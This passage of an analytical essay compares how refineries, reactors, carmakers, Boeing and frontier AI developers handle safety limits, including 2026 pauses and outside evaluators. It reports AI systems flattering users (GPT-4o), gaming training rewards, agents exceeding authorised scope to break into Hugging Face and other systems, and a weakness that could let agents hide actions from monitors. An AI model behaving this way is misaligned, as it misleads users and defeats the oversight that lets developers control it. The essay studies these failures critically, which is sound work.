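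### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, despite its own testers' doubts. This is the clearest case of a company doing so, though it involved no capability threshold. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

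OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It gave the favourable results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the update.

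A trial that measures whether users like a model is badly suited to detecting flattery, because flattery can make users like a model more. The testers, like Thiokol's engineers, had noticed a real problem but could not quantify it. In its account, OpenAI describes pressure from user approval, which a company selling subscriptions has good reason to want, but does not mention rivals or revenue.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. It could act this quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept the previous version. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user metrics look good. Until then, it had used its tests for faults such as deception mostly to track progress and had not blocked releases because of them.

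The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour, had discouraged sycophancy all along, so its limit on sycophancy was advisory. When OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026, it said current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Nine days before the GPT-4o rollout began, OpenAI added a clause on competitors to its Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

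OpenAI argues that an unprotected model elsewhere raises the risk for everyone and reduces the benefit of its own safeguards. This makes sense for misuse, because an attacker whom ChatGPT refuses can use the other model, so the refusal prevents little and inconveniences honest users. The argument is much weaker for a model that acts outside its instructions, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer to run.

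Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The clause makes the least careful company the point of comparison, and OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision closely followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. One advantage of the clause is that a publicly announced change is much easier to challenge than a gradual, unannounced one. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 posts on Astra, its most capable model.

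### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter unilaterally.

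The lists differ most on the most dangerous capabilities. For a model that could help experts create new biological weapons, the industry list calls for security that would probably have to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. In its own list, Anthropic promises protections that are at least as strong as those it already applies to less dangerous models and that cover more uses.

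Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead but cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot match their precautions. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to go ahead would be greatest.

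Anthropic defended the change by arguing that a lone pause could backfire. If a careful developer stopped and others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

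In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review of the new version, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. He says many now expect the company to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. He considers blaming competitive pressure alone an oversimplification, though not a false one.

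Whether a pause by one developer would make the world less safe depends on how quickly rivals would take its place and how much worse their safeguards are. Anthropic may be right about both. But without the pledge, it will have to judge them when it has the most to lose from stopping. The NRC and reactor owners agree on repair times in advance to avoid being in that position.

As a partial substitute, version 3.0 requires both the board and the Trust to approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on comparison with other companies' models, and it requires Anthropic to describe in its risk report how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

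### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work more than once in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) went beyond their authorised scope during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

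Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in simulated settings, called environments, and receives rewards for good results.

| Month in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or held back | Duration | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview | – | signs that the model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | changes to its training environments | about a month | faults were outpacing the reviewers |
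| July–August | OpenAI | reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | two weeks | the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra |
| July–August | OpenAI | its largest planned training run | until 28 August | the same |
| August | Anthropic | outside cyber tests and higher-risk training environments | several weeks for the environments, some longer | the incidents it had reported |
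| September | OpenAI | training of its most capable models | until 1 October | a research model had gained limited internet access |
| September | OpenAI | the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | no new date given | results of internal tests |

The companies have given few figures for the cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Its only figure is for monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Unlike idling a reactor, pausing training does not interrupt sales of models already on the market, so the developer loses time more than immediate income. The delay is still expensive, because customers can switch to whoever has the best model.

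OpenAI's new monitoring rules also put the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas at Davis-Besse and before the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to stop. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the most expensive of these decisions, because a finished product was close to sale. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites the model as an example of holding back a release to meet safety standards. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and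 another before it reaches customers.

### Astra's restricted cyber features

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, designated GPT-6 Astra the first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the broadly available version would refuse advanced cyber work and that only a small group of testers would have those features at first. OpenAI began the commercial release on 3 September.

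In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But on 18 August, eleven days after finding that Astra might be at that level, it was still promising to revise the framework, and some Astra training continued under stricter controls. In its September post, OpenAI set out the safeguards that such a model needs and judged that Astra's were sufficient. OpenAI can fairly say that it slowed down and strengthened its protections before declaring the threshold crossed, but it defined the standard and applied it to its own model almost simultaneously.

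In the post's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made eight would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the model. Filters and account monitoring are meant to catch what the model lets through, so the overall protection should be stronger than the model's refusals alone.

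OpenAI also tested whether models given very hard tasks would attack surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests.

Astra has a monitor that watches for unauthorised actions and pauses the task when it flags one. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task then stops, so the limit is enforced. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may instead get the chance to review the action and continue, which makes the limit closer to advisory. OpenAI expects false alarms and plans to reduce them. If they are frequent in the meantime, users may start continuing past each pause out of habit, as the Therac-25's operators did.

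Restricting the cyber features also hinders defenders, who use them to find flaws before attackers do. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a few vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI said it would extend access within weeks to all approved customers in that tier. This expansion was planned and publicly announced, so it is not drift, but the limit depends more on how well OpenAI vets customers as more of them get the model.

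### Before or after an incident

Only Anthropic's two early pauses clearly came before the company knew of any harm to outsiders. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Anthropic froze its training environments in April because staff were producing them "faster than our systems could vet them" and some rewarded the model for cheating. The freeze let the company rebuild its review process. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated each one only after fixing it. That spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

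These measures did not prevent the incidents. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. To test the effects of such flaws, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or were open to it. In cybersecurity simulations, that model went far outside its assigned tasks in pursuit of a high score. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly. The experiment supports the company's view that the spring clean-up helped, though Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause.

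At both companies, the strictest protections covered products more fully than tests. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but the agents were running in an evaluation. Anthropic's evaluators had also switched off the cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic writes that it "missed" evaluations in its security drive. Testing before release did not reveal the problem either. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic said that its auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

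OpenAI's longer pauses all followed the July incident or the one in September. The decisions on Astra's cyber features and on GPT-6.1 are better examples of preventive limits, because test results led OpenAI to restrict or withhold a model before customers had it. However, OpenAI made both decisions after a summer in which its agents had broken into another company's systems. The public record cannot show whether it would have been as strict without such an incident.

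### Laws and the White House accord

Both companies say competition makes such limits hard for one company to keep on its own. Anthropic wants a verifiable system for coordinating the pace of development across the industry. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI proposed around the start of December 2026 that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not lose out commercially.

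The European Union has the beginnings of such a system. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American regulator has this form of stop authority over AI models in general.

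American states have mostly built on the companies' own policies. GovAI says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European law all build partly on them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they may change it if they publish the new version with a justification. Such a law makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore a limit, but still lets the company decide what the limit is.

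Illinois has passed a law on audits of frontier developers. How much an audit achieves depends on what the auditor has to assess. Under its own policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, so a developer with an unsafe model could pass that kind of review.

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, critics compare leaving the rules to the companies with asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. The report also raises the question of who will pay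 the evaluators, most of which are small non-profits.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge from the finished model. Apollo is an evaluator and would gain work if companies embedded evaluators, but the Hugging Face incident, which happened during internal testing, supports its point.

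Anthropic has gone furthest in opening up to outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

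Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of permanently stationing inspectors in large banks. Bank inspectors, however, report to an authority that can order the bank to act. METR can publish a damning report, but Anthropic's executives still decide whether to release a model.

METR and the safety group Redwood Research had this kind of access in a pilot review at OpenAI. They found several weaknesses in its internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

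OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's plan. In the following weeks, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but wrote that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which sets a lower standard than Altman's pledge.

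## Why organisations exceed their limits, and what has made them hold

In most of the seven cases, the people or software enforcing the limit belonged to an organisation that would lose money by stopping.

| Case | Limit | Evidence behind it | Enforcer | Who paid for stopping | Early warning | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | tower level at 50% of the gauge | almost none on record | refinery staff | BP | high levels in most start-ups; vapour clouds from the stack | BP commissioned an outside review of its US refineries |
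| Therac-25 | high beam current only with the target in place | analysis that left out software errors | AECL's software | hospitals and AECL | an overdose in June 1985 | interlocks independent of the software |
| Davis-Besse | no leak through the pressure boundary | safety analysis | plant operators and the NRC | FirstEnergy | clogged coolers and filters | more thorough inspections of reactor heads |
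| Trucking | 11 hours' driving a day | fatigue studies with differing results | roadside inspectors | the driver | most drivers in a 1992 survey admitted violations | devices record driving time |
| Ford and Tesla | conditions the system can handle | Ford: braking tests below highway speed; Tesla: unclear | mostly the driver | drivers lost convenience, carmakers risked sales | a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016 | Tesla strengthened its warnings; the NTSB made recommendations after the Ford crashes |
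| Waymo | permitted areas, roads and weather | Waymo's own testing and crash record | Waymo and California's DMV | Waymo | a car passing a school bus in September 2025 | five recalls and a California freeway ban |
| Frontier AI | capability thresholds and required safeguards | mostly the developers' own tests | the developers | the developers | a model gaming its rewards in February 2026 | pauses, restricted features, outside evaluators |

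### Testing four causes

One reason organisations exceed limits is that the gain is often immediate, while the harm may take years to appear. Truck drivers are the clearest example, because a driver who earns nothing for time at the loading dock can make up the money by driving late that evening. Supervisors at Texas City kept to their schedule by postponing a repair, and FirstEnergy kept selling electricity. This explanation does not fit Waymo well, because the empty car that drove into a flood in San Antonio earned nothing by doing so. It also does not explain why some owners comply and others resist. The owners of all 12 reactors that the NRC put at highest risk in 2001 would lose sales during a shutdown, yet by mid-November the NRC was still in dispute with only one of them.

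Managers at Texas City, AECL and Davis-Besse also took past success as proof of safety. All three had been warned, but they counted injuries, successful treatments or gallons per minute, and those figures looked good. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen quotes a nuclear industry body that in 1986 called a plant's availability "an indirect index of safety", and replies that smooth production is necessary for safety but not sufficient. This cause hardly applies to truck drivers, many of whom knew they were breaking the rules, or to a new AI model, which has no track record when it goes on sale.

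The burden of proof fell on those who wanted a halt at Davis-Besse, at the hospitals that suspected the Therac-25, in Austin's dispute with Waymo, and at OpenAI before the GPT-4o update. It also falls on NHTSA when a carmaker refuses a recall. But at Texas City nobody in the control room was arguing for a halt, so the burden of proof played no part. A misplaced burden of proof explains why organisations override warnings, but not why they continue when nobody has raised the hazard.

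The most common cause in the table is that the people enforcing a limit depend on production. BP's supervisors, AECL's engineers, Waymo's Safety Board and the executives of AI companies all work for a business that makes money by continuing to operate. But financial independence is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for enforcing a limit. Waymo restricted its fleet on the day of the San Antonio flood, although it loses fares when it stops. The NRC sells no electricity, yet it let Davis-Besse run past the deadline.

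### A simulation of drift

Rasmussen described drift in words and diagrams. In 2021 Morrison and Wears turned his account into a system dynamics model, a computer simulation of quantities that feed back on one another. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) sets out the model's structure and extends it to shipping companies.

The model places an organisation's current practice, called the operating point, on a single scale where higher means safer. The true safety boundary lies somewhere below that point, but the organisation learns where only by having an accident. It therefore works with a marginal boundary, which is its own estimate of the true boundary plus a safety margin. Efficiency pressure pushes the operating point down, safety pressure pushes it up, and random excursions occasionally carry it further down.

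Drift occurs because two boundaries move. When operations cross the marginal boundary, the line at which people start to worry, and nothing happens, safety pressure rises sharply for a while. But the organisation also concludes that the new position is acceptable and lowers its estimate of the risk. This moves the marginal boundary further from current practice, so safety pressure weakens. The efficiency boundary moves too, because an organisation that has managed with less comes to expect that it can keep doing so. BP's second round of budget cuts is an example.

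A numerical example shows how the ratchet works. Suppose accidents happen below 20, the marginal boundary is at 40 and normal practice stays 10 points above it, at 50. An excursion of 16 points takes practice to 34 without harm, so the boundary drops to 34 and normal practice settles at 44. If the same shift follows each harmless excursion of 16, the second reaches 28 and the third reaches 22. The fourth reaches 16 and causes an accident, although it was no bigger than the others, so investigators will find very little that was different that day.

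Nizar and colleagues used their version of the simulation to test one remedy, making managers on shore aware of the shortcuts seafarers take to cope with their workload. They ran each variant 100 times. Over ten simulated years, companies whose managers knew the full extent of the shortcuts averaged 4.99 accidents, 42% fewer than the 8.56 at the other companies. Over one year, the averages were 0.26 and 0.40, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

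The percentages don't apply to real ships, because the quantities have no physical units and the researchers did not fit them to data. The model's structure is more useful. The ratchet in the example stops at its first step if a written limit cannot change after a lucky run, and efficiency pressure stops growing if managers don't build each saving into the next budget.

Another simulation includes the regulator. *Supplement S1*, the documentation for the paper *When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap*, describes a young technology that fails often while engineers learn to prevent the common faults. As failures become rare, the regulator sees less risk, trusts the operator more and agrees to a smaller safety buffer. Meanwhile, the operator gradually gives more priority to productivity. A disaster occurs when its likelihood exceeds the remaining capacity to prevent it. The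 NRC's lighter inspection of FirstEnergy, a "good performer", followed much the same course. However, the model has 43 parameters, and a modeller can probably reproduce most histories with that many, so it shows only that this explanation is coherent.

### Objections to drift theory

The most damaging objection to drift theory is that researchers choose its cases in hindsight, after an accident has happened. Rasmussen himself noted how easily investigators find broken rules after an accident. They would probably find as many at a plant that had never had an accident. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, writes that as many deviations may come before safe outcomes as before accidents.

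A list of deviations can prove little by itself. At Texas City, crews filled the tower beyond the gauge's range in 15 of 19 start-ups. If the explosion had struck one of the 19 at random, there would still have been a 79% chance of it striking one of those 15. The count alone therefore gives almost no evidence against the habit, and the case against it rests on the physical mechanism and the useless alarm. Comparing accidents only with other accidents doesn't solve the problem either. *Critical points of multiple defenses and system resilience reconstruction*, a study of shipping, finds one path to accidents that combines overloading, too few crew and bad conditions, and attributes it to economic motives. Judging the risk would also require knowing how many overloaded ships arrived safely.

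Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, goes further and says that variation in how people work is normally a "drift to success", because they are learning to handle uncertainty. Rasmussen would partly agree, since he thought organisations neither could nor should stop adapting their procedures. They disagree about how often adaptation uses up a margin that nobody can see.

Drift theory is also hard to refute, because it can explain both a plant that exceeds its limits for 20 years and then explodes, which has drifted, and one that doesn't explode, which has been lucky so far. Cook and Rasmussen's *Going Solid* (2005) widens the theory to sudden failures, such as when a hospital runs out of free beds and can no longer absorb a small disturbance. That is sensible for hospitals, but a theory that covers both slow and sudden change rules out less. Some of the cases can also be explained without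 drift. Waymo's school-bus fault arrived in a single software release, and the Therac-25's faults were errors in its program.

*Rasmussen and practical drift* replies to Dekker that broken procedures are only one part of drift, which also includes changes in priorities and in how people see risk. This is a fair account of the theory, though it makes drift harder to measure. A better reply is that some of the evidence does not depend on hindsight. NASA's records of O-ring erosion predate the Challenger accident, and the Australian offshore crew's improvised gas handling harmed nobody.

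A proper test of Rasmussen's model would record exceedances at many sites before any accidents, then check whether the sites under the most pressure moved closer to their limits and had more accidents. The trucking study comes closest. It found that drivers who could no longer stretch their hours drove less safely instead. Rasmussen's model would predict this, but so would the assumption that drivers respond to pay. The study's result on crashes, which matters most for the theory, is its weakest.

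### Can organisations be reliably safe?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and they are so tightly coupled that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds more parts and interactions.

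A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, instead studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents: air traffic control, the power company Pacific Gas and Electric, and US Navy aircraft carriers. They found that people there worried constantly about failure, trained heavily and passed decisions to whoever knew most at the time, whatever their rank. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor who sees a danger may suspend flying without asking a superior.

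Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He studied American nuclear weapons, which had never detonated by accident and so should have been a favourable case for the Berkeley group's optimistic view. He found many close calls in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin caused the alarm there to sound the order to scramble, and nuclear-armed interceptors were preparing to take off when an officer stopped them. Sagan also argued that military units hid their mistakes to avoid blame, so the organisation learned less than people would expect from its clean record.

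La Porte and his colleague Gene Rochlin replied that they had described how some organisations perform unusually well and had never claimed that accidents could not happen. Sagan's test is still better, because the Berkeley group picked organisations for their success, which is the hindsight problem in reverse, while Sagan picked a case that should have favoured his opponents.

The Berkeley findings also apply poorly to organisations under commercial pressure. The Navy loses no sales when a sailor halts flight operations, air traffic control was a government service, and the power company was then a regulated monopoly. But Perrow's pessimism does not fit most of the seven cases well either. An automatic trip on the Texas City tower, an interlock on the Therac-25's turntable and a lower top speed for BlueCruise were simple measures that engineers already knew how to build. His theory is more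 convincing for AI agents whose training, tools and test environments interact in ways their developers did not expect.

### Independent stop authority

Rasmussen notes that a company's separate safety department has no visible results when it succeeds, and predicts that it will be among the first things cut under economic pressure. The cuts to training at Texas City fit that prediction.

Waymo declined the Austin school district's request but obeyed the California DMV's order. This is the nearest thing to a comparison between asking and ordering, though it is rough because the hazards and costs differed. AECL likewise did not install the independent turntable check that Canada's regulator asked for. Four of the six known overdoses came after that request, and none came after regulators halted routine treatment.

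The power to stop a system can work quickly, but the NRC had that power at Davis-Besse and bargained instead of using it. Stopping a system can also cause harm, for instance by sending robotaxi passengers back to human drivers. No experiment has measured how much this power reduces accidents, and all the evidence for it comes from cases like these.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Nuclear technical specifications are the best example of a shutdown rule that holds under pressure, because the plant's owner cannot change them alone. NASA's constraint on shuttle launches and Anthropic's pledge to pause were easier to escape because each organisation could release itself.

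A fixed limit can also mislead, as the leakage limit at Davis-Besse did. A rule based on change, such as investigating whenever the leak rate doubles, would have drawn attention to the problem sooner but caused more false alarms.

### Counting exceedances

Rasmussen thought finding hidden faults sooner would do more for safety than making them rarer. Suppose a level gauge and a separate alarm each fail about once in ten years, independently, and nobody notices until the next check. With yearly checks, each is broken about 5% of the time, and both are broken at once about 0.25% of the time. Monthly checks cut the time both are broken to less than 0.002%, roughly 140 times lower. To get the same result with yearly checks, each part would have to fail 12 times less often.

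BP could have counted its exceedances for almost nothing by switching on software it already had, but managers might not have acted on the count. Cooke was proposing a system for reporting and following up small incidents, in *Learning from Incidents* (2003), when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry. *Rasmussen and practical drift* recounts that foam had come off the fuel tank on earlier flights. NASA had counted these incidents but treated them as a maintenance issue, and made a similar mistake to the one it had made with Challenger 17 years earlier.

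Penalties also give people a reason to falsify counts, as happened with the driving logs. Counts are probably most reliable when the people who supply them lose nothing by reporting a bad figure, but that is hard to arrange when the counts are also used for enforcement.

### Protecting people who report

American aviation tries to combine the two. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The scheme has collected many accounts of hazards, but reporting is voluntary, so they cannot be used to estimate how often violations occur. Nobody has run a trial of the scheme's effect on accidents.

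In the confidence-trap model, whistleblowers' reports raise the perceived risk and lead the industry to re-examine its practices before a disaster forces it to. The model assumes this effect, so its simulation is not evidence for it. In the cases, the main obstacle was often the response after someone had spoken up. Protection from dismissal would not have stopped Thiokol's managers from overruling their engineers. Such protection matters more at AI companies, where outside evaluators depend on staff to explain internal systems and, after the disputed dismissals at OpenAI, staff may fear losing their jobs for doing so.

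### The cap on Boeing's 737 Max

In January 2024 a door panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight near Portland, Oregon. The aircraft had left the factory without four bolts meant to hold the panel in place, according to Oman Observer's *Boeing can increase 737 Max production*. The NTSB held Boeing responsible for inadequate training and oversight, as FLYING's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production* reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) capped output at 38 Max aircraft a month.

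Boeing had strong reasons to want the cap lifted. A planemaker collects full payment only on delivery, as American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX Rate Increase* points out, and Boeing had debts to pay and was losing ground to Airbus. It had to satisfy the FAA before it could build more. Boeing's safety and quality plan of May 2024 tracked six measures, including hours of rework, shortages of parts, jobs still unfinished when an aircraft leaves the assembly line, and the share of staff judged proficient. FAA inspectors also reviewed the production lines.

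In October 2025 the FAA allowed Boeing to raise 737 MAX production to 42 a month. AviationPros reports that Boeing passed a "capstone review" for 47 a month in May 2026, after testing its production system at that rate, and that increases of about five aircraft a month are planned at intervals of roughly six months. Boeing has to show that it can handle a higher rate before adopting it, and the pause between increases gives defects time to appear. Reactor owners seeking a power uprate face a similar test.

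The production cap is a weak proxy for quality, because a factory can leave out four bolts at any production rate. The cap also restrained Boeing less than it might seem. Investigations and a strike kept output well below 38 a month in 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported, and slow wing production delayed a steady 47 a month in September 2026, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

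Outsiders also have little they can check. In Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026), chief executive Kelly Ortberg calls the performance indicators "very positive" without giving their values. Press accounts differ on when the cap ended. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* described a cap of 42 as still in force in May 2026. Shafaqna's *Boeing's new step to boost production* (2026), citing Reuters, says the FAA had removed it in October 2025. AirInsight (2026) reports that the FAA replaced the cap with performance-based oversight in March 2026 and has begun returning some of the work of certifying individual aircraft to Boeing. If so, Boeing regained part of the regulator's job while it was increasing production.

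The FAA's independence is also open to question. On the day Boeing announced the move to 47, the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters, "It's important for the country that Boeing is successful" (quoted in the Miami Herald, 2026). He was "absolutely comfortable" with 47 and expected further increases within months. He may well have been right about the factory, but a regulator who wants the company to succeed can find it harder to refuse an increase.

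Boeing now aims to build 52 of its 737 MAX aircraft a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. The increase depends on a new assembly line in Everett, Washington, and good results from the existing lines are weak evidence that the new line's crews will fit every bolt.

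## Hardware limits and software limits on deployed AI systems

A manager who wants to exceed a written limit can often waive it in a minute, whereas removing a mechanical stop takes tools and leaves a visible gap. This is a good reason to distrust limits that exist only in software, and the Therac-25 is the standard example. But no physical part could block much of what people want to limit in an AI system, such as where a taxi drives or what a language model helps someone do.

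### Six differences

A hardware limit acts through physical parts, such as a mechanical stop, a fuse or a separate trip circuit. A software limit acts through program code, a setting or a trained model. Firmware lies between them. It is a program stored inside a component, such as a motor controller, and people rarely change it. When they do, they usually use the maker's tools.

| | Hardware | Firmware | Software |
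|---|---|---|---|
| What it can bound | force, speed, travel, current, temperature | the same, with adjustable values | also place, weather, task and user |
| How it usually fails | wear, jamming or corrosion | wrong setting or design error | design error, bad sensor data or unfamiliar conditions |
| Who can change it, and how fast | someone at the machine, in minutes to weeks | a technician or the maker, in minutes | the vendor, remotely, in hours or days |
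| How engineers verify it | load tests and inspection | tests of each function | tests and sometimes proof; for trained models, only samples |
| Whether tampering shows | often, as a missing or altered part | if someone compares a checksum | only if protected logs or signatures exist |
| Machines affected by one change | one | one, or a fleet if the maker can update it remotely | often the whole fleet |

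Hardware limits can fail. At Texas City, worn parts had jammed the second liquid-level alarm. A design fault in a bolt is also present in every other bolt made from the same drawing. But wear reaches different machines at different times, so regular testing finds some worn parts before the rest fail, whereas a software error is in every copy from the first day.

Limits that depend on a trained model are the hardest to verify. An engineer can check a mechanical stop by driving the robot's arm into it at full speed. Ordinary code takes more work, but engineers can test every branch of a short program and sometimes prove that its output never exceeds a bound. Nobody can verify a large neural network by reading its millions of parameters, so its developers test it on a sample of inputs and estimate how it will behave on the rest.

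Leaving out a sensor is a physical change that weakens a software limit. A rule such as "slow down when the view is poor" may stay the same in the program while the car becomes less able to detect a poor view. When Tesla stopped fitting radar, its software could no longer use radar to check the cameras, and a software update cannot add radar to a car built without it.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers can put a simple limit that they can verify around a learned controller that they cannot. This is run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built versions for a small rover and for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright. The method works like this:

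1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a new speed. Nobody assumes that the proposal is safe.
2. A monitor, which is a short and simple program, compares the machine's measured state with a limit.
3. If the state is within the limit, a switch passes the proposal to the motors.
4. If it is not, the switch disconnects the learned controller and hands the motors to a fallback, a plain controller that engineers have verified. Often it just stops the machine.
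5. The monitor gives control back once the machine is safely inside the limit again.

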